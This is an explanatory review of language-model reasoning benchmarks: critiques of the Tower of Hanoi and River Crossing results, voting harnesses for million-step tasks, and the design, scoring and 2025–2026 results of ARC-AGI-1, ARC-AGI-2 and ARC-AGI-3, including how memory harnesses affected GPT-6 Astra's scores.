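Its first objection is that complete answers to the largest puzzles were too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens per move, a full list takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write only 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles of more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites an output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That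 may explain some of the shorter answers, but not wrong moves 40 or 50 steps into the list.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Its reasoning per request also became shorter once the puzzle was too hard, so the Apple finding about reduced effort held even when each answer was short.

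The objection about River Crossing was right. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the first version of the Apple paper counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. The revised version stops at five pairs. Lawsen writes that the models lost marks for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but the comment does not show that they did, and o1-preview had failed to identify most of the impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible.

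Shojaee and colleagues reply that their models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had great trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The puzzles were difficult because few routes led to a solution, and the number of pairs poorly predicted how difficult they were.

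Lawsen also asked several models, including OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weaker evidence of problem-solving, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models had surely seen the program before. The result also fits the Apple finding that supplying the method did not help, since models that already knew it would gain nothing from reading it. In both experiments, the difficulty was carrying out hundreds of steps by hand.

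Lawsen also raises a smaller objection about Blocksworld. The prompt Lawsen quotes requires the minimum sequence of moves, but the checker accepted any valid sequence, which is far easier to find. The word "minimum" does not appear in the prompt printed in the revised paper.

### One move at a time

If the difficulty is carrying out a long procedure in one answer, splitting the procedure across many answers should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning training. Each request contained the method, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. They repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted. GPT-4.1 mini solved the 20-disk Tower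 of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The voting was essential. If a model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on the same wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A model that is right 99.9% of the time has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If it attempts each move repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This works only if repeated attempts at the same move do not tend to fail together. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times.

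Individual moves did not become noticeably harder with more disks, which is strong evidence that the collapse came from producing a long solution in one go. This result is not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can plan, because the researchers supplied the method and the harness tracked the disks.

The approach works less well on Checkers Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 the method for each puzzle and compared several ways of dividing up the work. Both models ran at low effort and without tools. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot correct those moves, because the wrong answer wins. Different models also failed at different moves, so the difficulty did not depend on the puzzle alone.

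Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the models look ahead. When a model gave conflicting answers about a move, they had it predict the next eight moves from the current and previous positions, then took votes on that move. Looking ahead can expose a wrong move because it often leads to a dead end a few steps later. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 16 pieces of each colour, which takes 288 moves, and in 80% of runs with 17. In the Apple study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at 24 moves, though they had to write the whole solution in one answer.

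Newer models have also produced very long plans in a single answer. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 actions for the lift problem, longer than the full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. This is only one plan for a task with repetitive actions, but it shows that a reasoning model can produce a long answer correctly. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes GPT-5 Pro among its models, still reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution becomes too long for a model to track.

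## Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver has to discover the rule, whereas in Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi the rules are given in the prompt. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. The first set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. A non-profit foundation, ARC Prize, maintains both sets and runs a yearly competition.

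### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at a particular task, such as a board game, because developers can raise a system's skill to any level with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score may then be a poor guide to how the system would handle something new. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

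His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its averages and weights, each task contributes roughly

GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has prepared for. P is the relevant knowledge built into the system, its priors, and E is its relevant experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally novel tasks, both with P = 1. If one needed E = 1 and the other E = 9, the first scores 1/2 and the second 1/10, so the first is five times as intelligent by this measure.

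No general algorithm can find the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate this figure for a GPT model. ARC approaches the idea indirectly, by giving every solver the same few examples and requiring only priors that nearly all people have. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-1, equates the example pairs with experience and the rule the solver infers from them with skill.

### A small puzzle

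ARC grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the files store as the digits 0 to 9. The invented puzzle below uses black (0), blue (1), red (2) and grey (5).

```
          example 1     example 2     test
input     5 0 0 0       0 0 0 0       0 5 0 0
          5 0 5 0       0 0 5 0       0 5 0 0
          5 0 5 0       5 0 5 0       0 5 0 5

output    1 0 0 0       0 0 0 0       ?
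          1 0 2 0       0 0 1 0
          1 0 2 0       2 0 1 0
```

In the first example, one grey bar turns blue and the other turns red. The rule could be that the left bar turns blue, that the taller bar does, or that any bar three cells high does. In the second example, the blue bar is on the right and only two cells high, so the rule must be that the taller bar turns blue. The answer to the test is a blue bar three cells high and a single red cell.

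A person sees the puzzle as a picture. A language model typically receives the test grid, and writes its answer, as lists of digits with one list per row:

```
test      [[0,5,0,0],[0,5,0,0],[0,5,0,5]]
answer    [[0,1,0,0],[0,1,0,0],[0,1,0,2]]
```

The tall bar is a single block in the picture, but in the text other digits come between its cells. In a grid 30 cells wide, 29 digits would separate each cell from the one below it.

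An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts. Even in this small puzzle, a solver who knew only the size of the answer would have a trillion possible grids to choose from. The chance baseline is therefore practically zero, unlike in most of ChildPlay's tasks.

### How the design limits memorisation

Chollet based the puzzles on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that neighbouring cells can form an object. The bar puzzle requires the solver to treat a column of cells as one object and compare two heights, but no words or facts about the world. Each task also has its own rule, which stops a model from reusing a whole solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about the foundation's later benchmark of interactive games, argues that this uniqueness rules out memorisation, but different tasks can share steps, such as recolouring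 objects by size, and a model can practise those.

The foundation also hides most of the test tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The first evaluation set is public. The foundation does not publish the second, semi-private set, but some third parties may have seen its tasks, for example because testers sent them through a company's API. No third party has seen the third, private set, which decides the final results of the competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. OpenAI's commercial models run on its own servers, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private set.

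### The jump with reasoning models

From GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from zero to about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize said the model showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family".

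The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored lower. The table gives ARC Prize's own scores, in percent, for the released o3 and o4-mini, followed by scores from its *Results* for later versions. ARC Prize groups each generation's models in one entry, so the GPT-6 row covers Astra, Sol and Luna, and the score is presumably that of the best.

| Version | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
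|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 21 | 3 or less |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41 | 3 or less |
| o3, low effort | 41 | 3 or less |
| o3, medium effort | 53 | 3 or less |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, Luna) | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, later snapshot | 90.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 (Astra, Sol, Luna) | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-6.2 (Astra, Sol) | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Reasoning training is the most likely cause of the jump on ARC-AGI-1. More reasoning effort alone nearly doubled o4-mini's score, and among other companies' models, those that reason also score higher. In a comparison that ARC Prize published in June 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4% and xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5%, both without a reasoning step, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano scored 0%. Grok 3 Mini, which is smaller than Grok 3 but does reason, scored 16.5% at low effort.

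ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. Ten entries on the foundation's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all score 98.5%, which suggests that they fail on the same one or two tasks or that those tasks have debatable answers. ARC-AGI-2 hardly separates the newest GPT versions either. Each of its 120 tasks is worth 0.83 points, so GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 solved about 114, 113 and 115 tasks. ARC-AGI-2 still separates large models from small ones, as the result for GPT-5.6 Luna shows.

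### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

The second benchmark came out three months after the o3 preview, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, dates the start of the work to late 2021. The designers kept the grids, the core knowledge and the rule that each task must be unique. They wanted fewer tasks solvable by near-trivial methods, and a wider range of difficulty so that scores would distinguish good systems from very good ones.

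ARC-AGI-2 tasks require more steps of reasoning than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The bar puzzle would be more like them if a coloured cell in the corner of each grid determined whether the taller or the shorter bar turned blue. The solver would then have to find two rules and work out how one controls the other. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

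The designers also tested the tasks on people, and each evaluation task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. This shows that the tasks are fair, but not that a typical person would solve all 120.

The first reasoning models solved almost none of the redesigned tasks. At medium effort, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2. Scores recovered within about a year as later models came out. The consulting firm IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's figures as 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2, which was released a month later. GPT-5.2 introduced the "xhigh" effort level, so some of its gain may have come from longer reasoning rather than a better model. TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*, a page in a directory of AI tools, gives 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-5.5.

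### Practice on public puzzles

ChildPlay discounted the o3 preview's score because OpenAI had trained the model on ARC-AGI-1's public training set. The usual reply is that the public tasks exist for training. The technical report describes them as a way to teach core knowledge, and the hidden tasks have different rules. This is a good defence against the charge of cheating, but a less convincing defence of the score as a measure of efficiency. Practice on a thousand similar puzzles counts as experience (Chollet's E), which the leaderboard percentage does not take into account.

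Some models have clearly had a lot of this practice. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize noted that models had used the benchmark's correct colours in their reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention them. For example, a model given only the digits of the bar puzzle might write about grey bars. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC material, but not that it included the hidden tasks.

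A system trained only on ARC can also score well on it. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, trained an image-processing network from scratch using only ARC data. Before answering each new task, the network also trained on that task's examples, a technique called test-time training. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, more than the released o3 at medium effort, although it could not read text or play games. This supports the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

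A single correct grid may not show that a solver has learned the rule. A solver who has learned the rule about bars should be able to apply it to a wider grid or to bars that hang from the top. *PotARCin* examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can reuse a rule in closely related cases like these.

### The price of an answer

Another objection is that high scores come from heavy use of computation. The o3 preview gained less than 12 points by using 172 times as much computation. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that newer methods were simply overpowering ARC-AGI-1.

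Johan Land's solver is an example of how the money can be spent. It generates many candidate answers, some by reasoning in text, some from images and some by writing code. A judge model then reads all the reasoning in one long prompt and chooses among the candidates. Unlike a majority vote, the judge can pick a correct answer that only a few attempts reached.

The table compares this solver with others on ARC-AGI-2. The competition winner's score is from the private set, and the other scores are from the semi-private set.

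| System | Score, % | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 6.5 | $0.83 |
| o3-pro, high effort | 4.9 | $7.55 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 24 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Land's solver | 72.9 | $38.99 |

Spending more did not reliably raise scores. o3-pro cost nine times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower, and the competition winner outscored both at a fraction of the price. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

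Whether a high running cost counts against a system's intelligence depends on the kind of efficiency being measured. Chollet's formula accounts for the experience a system has had but not the electricity it uses, so running a model for an hour on two examples still counts as only two examples. But a system that tries thousands of candidate solutions may find the right one without much insight. The ARC Prize Foundation treats cost as part of the result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and excludes any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

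### Do text grids hold models back?

People see shapes at a glance, while a language model has to reconstruct them from lists of digits, so low scores might reflect the encoding rather than poor reasoning. Hu and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They placed each grid on a canvas and treated it as a picture, and their network did substantially better than earlier systems that had also trained from scratch. Having the layout probably helps a small network. Land's use of images alongside text is consistent with this, although his overall score does not show how much the images contributed.

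The results for newer GPT versions suggest that models can overcome the handicap of reading grids as lists of digits. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, so the encoding can explain at most about five failed tasks. Lists of digits also suit a model that writes code, since a program can look up any cell by its row and column. The encoding may well have lowered GPT-4o's score, but it is hard to tell by how much, because GPT-4o also lacked reasoning training.

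### The 2026 competition

The Kaggle competition avoids two of these problems, because its entries run on limited hardware and are tested on tasks that no outsider has seen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the 2026 target as 85% on the private set. The foundation released the results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the target, all with open-source systems that can run offline. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen's score is equivalent to 109.5 of 120 tasks, and the half is presumably possible because a task with more than one test grid can earn partial credit.

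EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The foundation had decided in advance to give it to the top scorer even if no one reached 85%, because 2026 was the last year of official Kaggle competition on ARC-AGI-2.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, where systems are tested on the semi-private tasks. Several agents, all running the same open model from Alibaba's Qwen series, separately write programs to transform the grids and test them on the puzzle's examples. For the bar puzzle, a program that turned the left-hand bar blue would pass the first example and fail the second, so the agent would revise it. Another agent then inspects the solutions and corrects the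 proposed answers.

The Qwen model has 176 billion parameters, and Frieder had to shrink it to run on four modest graphics processors within twelve hours. He removed some of its components and stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each, then trained the smaller model to recover what it had lost. He attributes the score to many such choices rather than any single one.

These results largely answer the objections about leaked tasks and heavy spending, but not the one about practice. Entrants could train on the public tasks and take months to design software for this one kind of puzzle. In Chollet's terms, that puts much of the skill into the system before it is given its first example. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the largest GPT-2, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. At high effort,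 o3 had scored 6.5%.

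## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Unlike ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the games include no solved examples to show what a right answer looks like. The player has to find out what the controls do and how to win by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

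### What the player sees

On each turn the player sees a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and chooses one action. Each game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a way to select any cell. After each action, the game shows the next frame, or several in a row if something moves across the screen. Nothing happens between turns, so the player can think for as long as they like. People see the frames as pictures, while language models receive them as text.

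Here is an invented fragment of a game, before and after the player presses a key.

```
before              after
0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 5 0 0 0 2 0       0 0 5 0 0 2 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0 0
7 7 7 7 7 7 7       7 7 7 7 7 7 0
```

The 5 has moved one cell to the right and a 7 has disappeared from the bottom row. A player might guess that each 7 stands for a remaining move and that the aim is to reach the 2. But the 2 could equally be a trap, and finding out takes more actions.

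The foundation's prompt gives the model hardly any help. It tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

The foundation set up its own game studio to make the games. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the developers could use objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things in a game pursue goals. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they looked for one program that could solve both. If it was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common.

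The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The developers aimed for a player pressing keys at random to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were less strict about first levels, and a random player wins one particular first level once in 355 tries. Random play therefore scores close to zero.

Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the rest. The other 110 share few mechanics with them. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

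### How the score works

For each level, let h be the human baseline, a typical number of actions for people who completed it, and let a be the number the model took. The level score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

or 0 if the model did not finish the level. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which later levels count for more:

E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

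E cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished, and the total score is the average of E over all the games. The foundation calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. (The paper's formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

Suppose a model plays a game with five levels and gets stuck on the last.

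| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.42 and the weights to 15, so the model gets 49.5% for the game. It could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%, no matter how few actions it had used on the first four levels.

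Squaring heavily penalises extra actions. A model that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score 25%. At five times the human number, it would score 4%, and the foundation stops the attempt at that point to save money. A score of 7.8% could therefore come from finishing a few levels efficiently or many levels slowly.

momom2, a forum user who read the paper, objects that the measure is close to binary, because it punishes anything below human efficiency and gives almost no credit for anything above it. The second half of this objection is right. The first half is overstated, since a model that needs a quarter more actions than the baseline still gets 64%.

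### How people did

To set the baselines, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

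The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the testers as a group but not of a typical tester. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. OpenAI later estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48%. The games used to rank models are harder than the public ones.

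The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It excludes those who got stuck, so matching it is harder than matching the average tester. But testers were paid for finishing games, not for using fewer actions, so they could probably have used fewer if they had tried.

The foundation changed the scoring soon after launch. It first used the second-best player's result as the baseline for each level, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that skill alone would not reach. In April it switched to the median player's result. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slightly weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. They also allow a model to reach 100% without matching people on every level.

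### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table gives percentage scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the moves, the frames and the model's visible replies. The provider adapter, which the foundation introduced when it tested GPT-6 Astra, uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

| Released | Version | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
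|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.2 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 7.8 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, best effort level | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any company's model, at 0.5%. A simple search method had done better in a 2025 preview contest, winning with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small image network that learned which actions would change the frame and had no language ability. The preview was too small to compare directly with the final benchmark, but it shows how little the language models' other skills helped them at first.

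GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4%. Any finished level earns at least about 4%, so the model completed at most a tenth of the levels, counted by weight. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed the scores to three recurring reasoning errors. Prompted by this analysis, OpenAI looked at its own model's attempts and found another cause.

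### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its researchers found when they read the records of play.

First, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose that, after ten moves in the invented game above, Sol concluded that the row of 7s was a move counter. Before the eleventh move, it would still have its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies. But unless it had written the conclusion in one of those notes, Sol would have to work out again what the row meant.

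Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so a model playing that level would lose the record of its opening moves, and of all earlier levels, before reaching the end.

OpenAI then connected the games to the model through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to programmers, and turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. With this setting, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and played more consistently. The second, called compaction, gives the model a summary to continue from when the conversation gets too long, instead of deleting text.

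With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

The experiment is convincing, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a higher score. Neither setting contains any hint about the games, and token use fell, as expected if the model had been spending tokens on working out again what it had already learned. But Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so forgetting explains only part of its poor performance.

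### GPT-6 Astra's results

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the scores in percent and the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars, using figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
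|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. The 99.9% score is the best of six runs, but the worst was 96.7%, so choosing the best matters little.

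With the standard harness, reasoning effort mattered a lot, and oddly, Astra did twice as well with reasoning off as at low effort. A likely explanation is that with private reasoning off, the model writes its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it would reason briefly in private, and that reasoning would be lost.

The results with reasoning off also suggest that the adapter helped mainly through how it handles a long history. If the "none" setting really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, yet it still led by more than 60 points. The foundation did not test the two memory features separately, so this is only an inference.

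More effort mostly made the runs cheaper, presumably because the model needed fewer turns to finish, but they were still expensive. The high-effort run with the adapter cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize staff had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. They now describe the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

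Counting actions favours a player that thinks a lot before it moves, because the count excludes thinking. The foundation chose this measure to assess how much experience of a game a player needs. The result therefore does not show that Astra learned the games with less effort than a person.

### The notes Astra wrote

Astra chose what to write down for later turns, and it developed a compact shorthand. Three of the notes below come from s5i5, a game where the player extends, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms. The last comes from wa30, where the player can carry things.

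| Note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, how far a hub has turned, and the lengths of mechanisms |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10, in order |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Which cell to select for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, and where the player is, what they carry and which way they face |

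ARC Prize calls these notes a symbolic world model, a description of the game's objects and rules that the player can use to predict what an action will do. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. Astra's notes are good evidence that it had worked out the rules, since nothing in the prompt mentions a hub or a mechanism. The plan in the second note also depends on having some idea of what each change leads to.

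Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by this. He has long criticised language models and argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The four notes were chosen for display from long runs, so they don't show how robust it is, but the near-perfect scores on 55 unfamiliar games show that it is reliable at least within this kind of game.

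The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that lets the model write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared the predicted movements with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't write programs or even use a scratch pad.

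### Which score measures the model?

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

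TNW is right about the comparison, but the headline goes too far. When OpenAI gave Sol similar memory features, it reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones. OpenAI's July setup may have differed from the foundation's adapter in other ways, but a gap this large must come mostly from the model. Astra was much better than Sol whether or not it could keep its reasoning.

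TNW also argues that OpenAI sells a model, not the system that scored 99.9%. This objection is weaker because, as TNW says, any developer can use the same features, and OpenAI had already built retained reasoning and compaction into ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize originally opposed using special harnesses on the official leaderboard. It had tested one from Duke University that let a model search its history with code. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the frames well enough, but that a hand-built harness could contain so much human insight into particular games that its score would be a poor measure of the model. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

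A general memory feature, by contrast, contains no strategy for these games. ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. It now reports scores from both the standard harness and the adapter, and says that they measure different things. The standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms and leaves each model to select what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. On the games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

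The adapter score is probably more informative than the standard score about whether GPT models generalise. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that removes this memory partly measures how well a model takes notes. The standard score is better for ranking models, and on it Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a larger gap between harnesses than Astra, with 49.8% on the standard one and 97.5% with an adapter. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter, and that ARC Prize confirmed the result.

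TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five benchmark figures in its announcement after publication, including one for how often Astra makes things up, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. None of the five was an ARC-AGI-3 score, but a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave a higher figure. The two figures match ARC Prize's results at max and high effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a better one. Chollet gave the standard score as 66% in a post, while the foundation's table lists 62.7%.

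### Harnesses from outside

Other groups have raised scores without changing the models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced a harness called Schema. With Schema, a model first decides which parts of the frame are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

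In the invented game above, the first version of such a program might move the 5 one cell to the right whenever the player presses the key. If the 5 stopped at a wall in the game itself, the program's prediction would be wrong, and the model would add a rule about walls.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and two Claude models together scored about 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Harness designers can also study the public games. Even so, Sol had scored only 13.3% on the same games in the official test, so it could evidently work out many of the rules when the harness made it test its ideas systematically.

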